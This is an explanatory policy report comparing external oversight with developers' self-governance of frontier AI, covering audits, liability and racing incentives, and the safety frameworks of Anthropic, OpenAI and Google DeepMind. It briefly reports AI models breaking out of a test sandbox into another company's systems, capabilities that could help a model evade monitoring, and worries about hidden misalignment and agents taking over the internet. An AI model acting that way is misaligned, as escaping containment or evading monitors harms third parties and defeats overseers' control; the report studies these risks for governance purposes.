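# External Oversight and Self-Governance in Frontier AI Development

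## What external oversight means and which decisions it could cover

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than one year behind the best. Legislators often use the amount of computation used in training instead. Few companies build such models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek. "Developers" here means these companies, not the far larger number of businesses that build products on models trained by others.

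The company that makes a frontier model also makes most of the decisions about whether it is safe enough. Under self-governance, a developer sets its own safety rules, checks its own compliance and decides what happens after a failure. Under external oversight, a body the developer does not control does the checking, with some access to information and some power to publish its findings or compel the developer to act. In practice the two are combined, and the balance between them changes over a model's life.

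### One model, from training to release

The development of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, shows where the decisions fall. Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous body of data. In post-training, the developer turns the model into a usable assistant, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. The developer saves copies of the model during training, called checkpoints or snapshots, and can test any of them.

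OpenAI's largest training run to date was for Astra and used more than 100,000 specialized processors in Texas, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Someone has to decide whether to start a run of that size and whether to stop it. In July 2026 it emerged that other OpenAI models, during a test of their hacking skills, had broken out of their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI still halted some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it tightened isolation and monitoring. It then continued with smaller runs, and restarted a large reinforcement learning run only on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the pause, the new requirements and the restart as the company's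 own decisions.

Developers often start using a model inside the company before anyone outside can. This is called internal deployment, whether or not a public release follows. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, an Astra model had to pass alignment evaluations (tests of whether it keeps to what its developers and users intend) before internal use. Staff could use Astra models more broadly as coding agents only after a period of restricted use.

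Approving a model for internal use is a bigger decision than approving office software. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that models inside a company often run with fewer safeguards than the public version, and may have permission to read the company's private code or launch training runs. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a provider may use some models only internally for their whole lifetime.

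Safety testing goes on throughout, but its results matter most when the developer has to decide how dangerous the model is. OpenAI's safety framework, its published policy linking dangerous capabilities to tests, safeguards and release decisions, has a top level of cyber capability called Critical. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

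OpenAI's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser-engine flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws were in the model's training data, so it also tested Astra on 20 newer ones. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Based on these results and expert assessments, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, a first for one of its models. OpenAI made this decision itself, though outside groups also ran tests, including the security firm Irregular, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body.

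The next decision is whether to release the model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. On September 1, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm." Two days later, a limited set of organizations got access, and paying customers were due to follow within days. eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August.

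Developers can release a model with different capabilities for different users. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. In June 2026 Anthropic went further and released one set of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) in two forms, both described in its *System Card* (2026). Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it.

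Companies keep making decisions after a model launches. Within four weeks of Astra's launch, OpenAI had added two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to its system card, and then "dots," always-on agents that run on Astra. An always-on agent needs different tests from a chat assistant, even if both run on the same model. New information can also change the risk assessment for a whole family of models. With its 5.1 update, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had left it less certain.

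### Testing a model and auditing a company

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. The two are easy to confuse when an outsider runs the evaluation.

UK AISI evaluated Astra with four tests relevant to how well humans can monitor the model's reasoning. It found capabilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but said it had not directly tested whether Astra succeeds in doing so. It had limited time and could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent. The evaluation did not cover the questions an audit would, such as whether OpenAI's staff kept to the period of restricted use, whether the encryption of saved checkpoints worked, and how the company weighed the findings when it decided to release the model.

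Buck, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post by a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, makes a related distinction between generating facts and analyzing evidence. Capability tests by UK AISI or by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, generate facts. METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk was analysis: METR judged whether the company's evidence supported its conclusion. For that work Anthropic shared existing internal documents and answered METR's questions in writing and in conversation, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) recount in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

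Buck doubts that one organization should necessarily do both jobs, since they require different skills, and finds it odd that papers such as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) combine them. *Frontier AI Auditing* does call for both in an audit, but it would let a lead auditor bring in subcontractors with different skills, which narrows the disagreement. Either way, a developer can collect many outside test results without any outsider checking how it reasoned from those results to a release.

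Brundage and colleagues wrote that audits in the full sense did not yet exist as of December 2025, though they counted METR's review among the first to reach the lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels, which rank how much confidence an audit can give. Most outside evaluators had only the access an ordinary user has. They tested models far more than they examined how companies manage risk, and they did so once, without checking again when the developer changed the system.

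A sound audit of one model can still give a misleading picture of the company, and Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this happens. The auditor may examine the flagship product while the company runs a riskier model elsewhere, perhaps a "helpful-only" version built to comply with any request. The developer may later add a tool or loosen a filter, which changes what the system can do even though the model stays the same. Parts that pass separately may be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat does damage when software has it carry out a long task with many steps. The company may also leave its model weights poorly protected even though its public service is secure, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the public safeguards.

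The paper concludes that an auditor should examine the whole company, including its models and systems, computing hardware and governance. Hardware is included because records of its use can reveal a large, unannounced training run. Many of the paper's authors work for organizations that carry out assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some stake in the answer. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, is more reserved. It sees outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work, valuable "in appropriate contexts," with the mix depending on the model and the developer's existing expertise.

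### Four questions to ask of any check

Whether the subject is a model or a company, the worth of a check depends on four things:

1. Who does the checking, and who pays them?
2. What can they see?
3. Against what standard do they judge?
4. What can they compel or publish?

The audit of company accounts is the most familiar case of external oversight. In the United States, managers of a public company prepare its financial statements and an outside accounting firm examines them. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an audit committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, has chosen the firm, as *Spotlight* (2025) from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors, explains. The company still pays the firm, an arrangement known as auditee-pays. In the purest form of this arrangement, the company also chooses its auditor.

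Auditors can see a company's books, transaction records and other relevant documents. They judge its financial statements against a common set of accounting principles, and they must follow rules for the audit itself. Under PCAOB's *AS 3101*, the standard for the auditor's report, they must plan their work to get "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee, that the statements contain no material misstatement. Auditors cannot rewrite a company's accounts. They give an opinion, which the company files with the securities regulator and any investor can read. The PCAOB also inspects audit firms and publishes the results for each firm, according to its *Investor Bulletin*.

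Even so, auditors missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues warn about audit firms that draw most of their revenue from a few large clients. An audit can fail despite good access and a clear standard if the auditor cannot afford to lose the client.

The answers are nearly the opposite for UK AISI's test of Astra. UK AISI is a government body, so it does not depend on fees from OpenAI. But it had access to the model for only a limited time, and it measured capabilities without setting a pass mark. OpenAI published the results in its own document and made the release decision itself.

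The question of standards is easy to neglect because an audit against a weak standard looks much like an audit against a good one. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required employers to commission audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

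### Largely self-governed, not ungoverned

This report examines the claim that frontier AI development is largely self-governed. For most of the decisions in Astra's history, OpenAI wrote the rule, judged whether it had met the rule and chose what to do next. But OpenAI also faced outside requirements. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how its practices fit the requirements of California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Governments can also intervene abruptly. According to Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, access to the two models stopped on June 12, 2026, three days after the date on their system card, following a US export-control directive.

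A law can bind a company and still leave it most of the judgment. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain of this kind, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies get the power to verify their claims.

How much external oversight an AI system receives depends as much on its stage of development as on the country. Kwon and Casper reviewed the EU's rules, the California and New York laws and one federal bill, as they stood in January 2026, and found that obligations apply mainly once a company releases a system to outside users. After release, customers, researchers, journalists and competitors can also scrutinize the system without any law requiring it. While a system is used only internally, outsiders know only what the company chooses to tell them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear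 power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols to the regulator before testing.

Some rules do cover internal use. Under SB 53, developers must assess catastrophic risk from it and send the state quarterly summaries. The EU code calls for developers to describe how a model has been used, including to build or test other models. Charnock and colleagues observe that neither specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployments. The federal bill, by contrast, would tie enforcement only to outside release, so it would not be enforced against a model kept inside the company, however capable the model was.

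Kwon and Casper also found no mechanism in SB 53 for independently verifying the quarterly summaries, which seems inconsistent with the word "verify" in Singer and colleagues' description. Much depends on how California implements the law, and Singer and colleagues were still offering advice on that in November 2026.

Checks are weaker at the earlier stages, which shape what is released later. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of release because developers use their models to help build the next ones. For example, OpenAI said Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training.

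## Why developers' own incentives may not be enough, and the case that they are

A developer that makes most of its safety decisions alone may still make them well, because it has a business to protect and nobody knows its models better. Advocates of outside checks have to explain why a competent company run by well-meaning people would still take risks that the public would refuse. The explanation involves who bears the harm, who has the information, and how competition affects a company that waits.

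### Who pays when a release goes wrong

Suppose, using fictional numbers, that a company would earn $2 billion more by releasing a model than by holding it back, but that release brings a 1% chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. The company would bear at most $50 billion of that damage, because that is all it is worth. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, and courts cannot collect money that a bankrupt company does not have.

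On average, the two sides of the ledger look like this:

- **For the company:** $2 billion − (1% × $50 billion) = a gain of $1.5 billion
- **For society:** $2 billion − (1% × $1 trillion) = a loss of $8 billion

The company breaks even at a 4% chance of disaster, and society breaks even at 0.2%. At any risk between those figures, a company that calculates correctly but considers only its own finances will release a model that society would want it to hold back. It will also spend too little on safety. A safeguard that halved the 1% risk would save society $5 billion on average but the company only $250 million, so the company would reject it if it cost more than that.

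The example leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay, which could be a great deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If this release brought the public more than $8 billion of extra benefit, it would be worth the risk after all. Nobody can tell from the company's profit whether it would, because its accounts leave out the extra benefit and most of the damage.

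Liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause, narrows the gap, but only up to the $50 billion. Amodei does not think liability is enough by itself and wants to add regulation to it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees, writing in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that liability "cannot do the job on its own" because the incentives do not line up.

### What only the developer knows

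In practice, outsiders would have to rely on the company for the 1% figure, because it holds the training records, the internal test results and the logs of what its models did when nobody outside was watching. Customers can judge a model's speed and accuracy for themselves, but they cannot see near misses.

A company's record is also little help in judging how careful it is when the harm is rare. If each release carries an independent 1% chance of disaster, a company has an 82% chance of making 20 releases without one, so a reckless developer's record would most likely look the same as a careful developer's.

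The developer may also misjudge the risk. When several companies estimate the same risk in good faith, some will guess too high and others too low. The company with the lowest estimate has the least reason to hold back, so the most optimistic company tends to set the pace of development.

Outside testers can correct such errors, but a company can ignore a bad result if it faces no consequences. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers cannot change companies' behavior by themselves. Bogen also wants measurement standards, channels for reporting failed checks and a duty to fix the problems testers find.

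For a company that weighs costs and benefits, a rule deters violations only if:

**chance of detection × penalty > what the violation saves**

If skipping a required safeguard saves $100 million (another fictional figure) and the authorities catch one violation in ten, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion to deter the company. A $50 million fine would fail even if they caught every violation. If the chance of detection drops below 0.2%, the fine would have to exceed the $50 billion the company has, so no fine would be large enough.

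"Detection" here means that someone notices the violation and can prove it, and that an authority is willing to act. "Penalty" can include lost customers and staff as well as fines. The saving may be time rather than money, and a few weeks' lead over a rival could be worth far more than the safeguard would cost. A regulator can depend less on detection and penalties by requiring approval before release, though it still has to detect a company that releases a model without approval or uses it only internally.

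### Why each company may race

Competition adds a further problem, even if companies know the risks perfectly. In the table below, two companies each choose whether to wait for more safety work or race ahead. The payoffs are fictional, Company A's is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | Company B waits | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Company A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

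Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose whether to race or wait. If B waits, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by waiting. A does better by racing in both cases, and B faces the same choice. So both race and get 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had waited. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* applied the term to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind after their appearances at Davos in January 2026.

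If racing carried an expected penalty of more than one point, waiting would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and each company would get 3 points. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a rule that it would not follow alone.

The result depends heavily on the value of 4 for racing alone. A company that fears the technology might value that outcome at only 2, because it could win the race and still suffer the disaster. If both companies felt this way, each would be happy to wait as long as it was sure the other was waiting too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. To keep waiting, the companies need proof of what their rival is doing, rather than the penalty for racing that a prisoner's dilemma requires.

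Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, supports both readings. Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, which makes sense in an assurance game. But it also described an "enormous" incentive to defect quietly, because a company that kept going while others paused could inherit the lead, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Companies that deal with each other for years can punish a defector by racing again, but they have to notice the defection first, and Anthropic considers training runs far easier to hide than missile silos.

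OpenAI's partial halt to frontier training in the summer of 2026 is a limited counterexample. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, noted that one could read the slowdown as a sign of how powerful the models had become. OpenAI slowed down without its rivals, but it did so after its own models had broken into another company's systems, when a repeat would have hurt OpenAI directly. The halt is weaker evidence that a company would give up its lead because of a danger that the whole industry shares.

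### What the companies said they would slow down for

In 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said that slower progress could be good. They attached different conditions, some of which loosened over the year.

Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis set the most demanding condition for a pause. Asked at Davos whether he would support one if every company and country joined, he answered, "I think so." On those terms, a refusal by any one country would release everyone else. In September, Hassabis said Amodei's plan for slowing down was the correct direction but its details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

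In its June essay, Anthropic argued that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic acknowledged that one company could pause immediately, but thought this would mostly change which company was in the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations described the proposal as an extremely complex process of arms control, and an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that it could work only if both the United States and China took part.

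By September, Amodei had separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it would do only with others. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, regardless of what its rivals did. Common limits on the rate of progress would require companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and some of that coordination would need government support. One reason is that antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors and might stop developers from agreeing to pause (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Coordination with authoritarian governments would come last and would depend on verification.

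Amodei's "pacing" also means less than a pause. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Anthropic had viewed pausing more favorably in June.

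OpenAI moved furthest from making its actions depend on what others did. In June it called for an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown when needed, Gizmodo reported. In early September its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the company was open to slowing down, potentially alongside other developers, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). Days later Altman welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to begin. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reported that OpenAI was now writing safety cases, which are explicit arguments that an activity is safe enough, before training runs likely to raise capability significantly. Altman accepted that the shift would have a downside, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing'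 AI Development* (2026).

A safety case can delay a training run, but it doesn't limit how fast a company's models improve. Agreeing on such a limit is harder. Altman has taken employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how difficult pacing is, and that getting every frontier developer to agree on a method would be even harder.

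A sceptic could point out that a conditional offer commits a company to nothing until the others meet the condition. Semafor reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed to sell shares to the public when they made their June statements, so they had reasons to look responsible and to keep growing. Giving evaluators access and writing safety cases are better evidence of intent, because they require something of the company now. Pressure also came from inside the companies in July, when more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked Washington to help build a plan for slowing AI (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

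### The case for leaving developers in charge

Developers already have a financial reason to prevent many harms. Suppose the fictional $2 billion release carried, instead of the disaster, a fault with a 50% chance of costing the company $6 billion in cancelled contracts. The expected loss would be $3 billion, so the company would fix the fault before release without any regulator. Wrong answers, outages and leaks of customers' data often work this way, because customers notice them and can switch to a rival, leaving the company to bear much of the loss. An outside check would mostly add expense, since the company would fix these problems anyway.

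Amodei thinks market pressure can also improve safety practices that customers do not directly pay for, and calls this a "race to the top." When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose Anthropic because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

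This mechanism is plausible, and it needs no inspectors. But it rewards what job candidates can see, such as a published risk report, and they usually can't see how much care went into an internal decision. Mowshowitz likes the dynamic but worries that candidates may cite a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how important the practice is. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's version of "the top" woefully inadequate. If so, the other companies are racing toward a standard that is still too low. Amodei does not claim that the market is enough. The November essay calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and proposes legislation.

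The most obvious advantage of self-governance is expertise. Developers employ many of the people who best understand frontier models, and those people see problems during training that an inspector would find months later, if at all. An outsider who understands the system poorly may demand useless tests and miss the important ones.

This is a good reason to have developers run tests and design safeguards, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk everyone else should accept. That decision, like setting the right level of air pollution, is not a technical question. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* stresses the need to direct labs' decisions toward the public interest. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledged in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at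 full speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Rules for AI go out of date quickly, and a company can rewrite a policy much faster than a legislature can amend a law. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello. Within four years, models went from barely managing one sensible line of code to writing most of the leading AI companies' software. A law designed for the earlier models would have been useless for the later ones.

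Companies' own rules also become outdated. Altman said in September that the industry's existing safety frameworks had concentrated on the release of finished models and did not cover development. OpenAI could respond at once by requiring safety cases, and defenders of self-governance value that speed, but it could drop the requirement just as quickly. This flexibility is mostly useful for ordinary product faults, because customers soon punish a bad change. However, when a risk is hidden, nobody outside the company may notice that the rule has become weaker. Legislators can reduce the problem by writing duties into law, such as assessing risk and reporting incidents, and leaving the technical tests to a body that can update them.

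**Regulatory capture**, in which an industry comes to control the body meant to regulate it, is a serious danger in a field with so few large companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that startups and open-source developers would have a much harder time, and that the richest companies were lobbying hardest for regulation. A captured regulator could be worse than none, because the large companies would still effectively write the rules, but with legal protection from competitors and official approval.

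This objection is strong where the market already disciplines developers, because weaker competition would remove some of that discipline. It carries less weight against checks on catastrophic risk, because self-governance already gives a company the control over the rules that it would gain through regulatory capture, and lawmakers can exempt small developers whose models are far from the frontier. They cannot easily exempt a small developer that reaches the frontier, since a disaster caused by its model would do as much damage as one caused by a large developer's.

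**Early rules can entrench mistakes.** A government that acts early may lock in the wrong rules, while one that waits for firm evidence may get it too late. Researchers call this the evidence dilemma. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study with the extra time. Hassabis went further in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, saying that regulating something people do not yet fully understand will almost certainly produce the wrong regulation, which does more harm than no regulation (relayed in Chinese by 程, 2026, in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*).

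How long a government should wait before regulating depends on how the evidence arrives. Common, visible faults steadily produce evidence without doing much harm, so a government can watch and learn. With a rare catastrophe, the first clear proof may be the catastrophe itself. The Hugging Face break-in falls somewhere between the two. It did minimal economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. The dilemma over when to regulate is also less severe for rules that produce evidence, such as testing and incident reports, than for rules that prescribe a particular safety technique. Hassabis's July proposal roughly follows this approach, with a standards body that would begin with voluntary reviews before release and could later make them mandatory.

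**A national law may not bind rivals abroad.** Such a law changes the payoffs in the race table only for companies under its jurisdiction. If Company B is in another country, penalizing Company A alone may put B in the lead. Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Amodei had earlier said, in remarks quoted by The AI Daily Brief, that American companies could not slow down because of geopolitical adversaries.

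By November, Amodei was answering that the United States had enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and had other ways to hold China back, such as export controls. How far this is true depends on the size of the lead and the length of the delay. A two-week audit uses up little of a lead of several months, and one that runs alongside training may use up none, but an open-ended pause could use up all of it. Foreign competition is therefore a much better argument against a pause than against outside audits.

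## How companies' own safety frameworks decide what is safe

A developer that decides for itself when a model is safe enough usually writes down in advance how it will decide. Anthropic published the first such safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta followed. Under each framework, if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place before going further. Some laws now require developers to have a framework, but the companies still write the contents.

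A written rule should be harder to bend under commercial pressure than a good intention. That only works if people can tell when the rule's condition has been met and the company can't rewrite the rule once it becomes expensive to follow.

### Following a biology threshold from test to decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on December 2. It sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known kind of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it can substitute for one of the world's few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic has in mind a team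 with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19.

These thresholds are descriptions, so someone has to decide how much help is "significant," and whether a model that answers written questions well could really replace an expert in a laboratory. Tests inform the decision, but in October 2024 Anthropic stopped fixing in advance which tests count or what score crosses the threshold, on the grounds that prespecified evaluations might miss new risks or be far too cautious. That is a fair scientific point, but outsiders cannot check a judgement made from many kinds of evidence as easily as they can check a score against a number.

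At the lower threshold, Anthropic promises classifiers (separate models that block dangerous requests and answers), controls on who can get exemptions, rewards for people who find ways around the protections, and security against theft of the model weights. At the higher threshold, it promises protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses, and promises to tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon. It recommends much more for the industry, including security at roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research institute RAND, but does not promise to meet that recommendation unilaterally. The policy would therefore not necessarily require Anthropic to hold back a model that crosses the higher biology threshold.

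Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a risk report. It must cover the threats, test results, safeguards and remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. At least 200 employees see the full final report, and the public gets a redacted version. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misaligned models on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One supporting claim is only that it is "somewhat unlikely" that training produced hidden, pervasive misalignment. In the same report, Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the assessment.

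Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, "make the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" and any plans that follow from it. The policy has no formula for making this decision and no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower biology threshold, which called for the full set of classifiers and access controls. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November verdict in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

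Anthropic wrote the higher threshold itself and reworded it in May, six months before applying it to Mythos 5.2. It said the new wording tracked the real threat better, which may well be true. But when a company can change its own rules between assessments, outsiders have to trust that it had good reasons for the change.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind do it

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model rated Critical could create new routes to severe harm, and safeguards are also required during development. Because Astra's cyber abilities were rated Critical, the safeguard requirement applied to its development as well as its launch.

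The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, accepts or rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and the board can reverse the decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process as decisions about models, so the people who apply the rules also approve new ones.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version appeared in September 2025, uses "critical capability levels." Testers set an alert threshold below each level so that a model should trigger a warning before it becomes dangerous. The company then draws up a response plan and, before release, a safety case arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. The February 2025 version named internal bodies that could approve the plan, including the company's AGI Safety Council. Google itself revises the framework, and did so twice in the 16 months after the first version.

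Early warning is a good idea for any of these companies because a large training run can make a model much more capable between two tests. The company determines how early the warning comes by choosing where to set the alert, but a wider safety margin causes more false alarms and delay.

### When Anthropic crossed its own research threshold

Anthropic also has a threshold for automated research, because AI that greatly speeds up AI research would make every other danger arrive sooner. The company considers this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably involve automation.

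Doubling here means making as much progress in one year as two normal years would bring. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power grows 3 times and the efficiency of algorithms also grows 3 times:

- **One normal year:** 3 × 3 = 9 times
- **Two normal years:** 9 × 9 = 81 times

A company moving at double the pace would get the 81-fold gain in a single year. The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

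Under the July revision, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI tools and the tools only restored it. AI would have doubled the pace compared with no AI, but the trend might just continue as before. The company admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize."

Zinner (2026) traced Anthropic's subsequent statements in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. The evaluator METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from its figures. When a measurement is that close to the threshold, the choice of baseline can determine whether the threshold is met. On November 9, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The next day, it told the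 US securities regulator in a share-sale filing that the model had met it.

Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out. The November 9 assessment covered a single model, while the filing was based on what Anthropic expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Acting on expectations makes sense, because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already done. Anthropic had also admitted in an earlier filing that it noticed one significant acceleration only afterward. But investors and the public can do little to check a forecast. Anthropic did not say in the filing which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

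Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of its models' alignment. Some of this work appears in a public roadmap of goals. Anthropic says it will openly grade itself on these goals, but that they are "not hard commitments."

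Anthropic has completed at least one of its roadmap goals early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the goal was for an automated system to find ways around Anthropic's biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the outside participants in its reward program. Anthropic compared the two using reward programs that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete on October 6, almost three months before the deadline. A specific goal with a deadline is much easier to hold a company to than a promise to be careful, but Anthropic set this goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

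Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a risk report has significant redactions and covers a model that the company has judged to cross the research threshold. A finding about models that do not exist yet does not clearly trigger that requirement. Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications."

### What happened to the promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models, which it described in 2024 as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards." But a footnote in the 2024 policy let Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, provided Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

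Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the general promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It still commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving a model that crosses the research threshold:

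- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All its close competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay as needed to match their protections.

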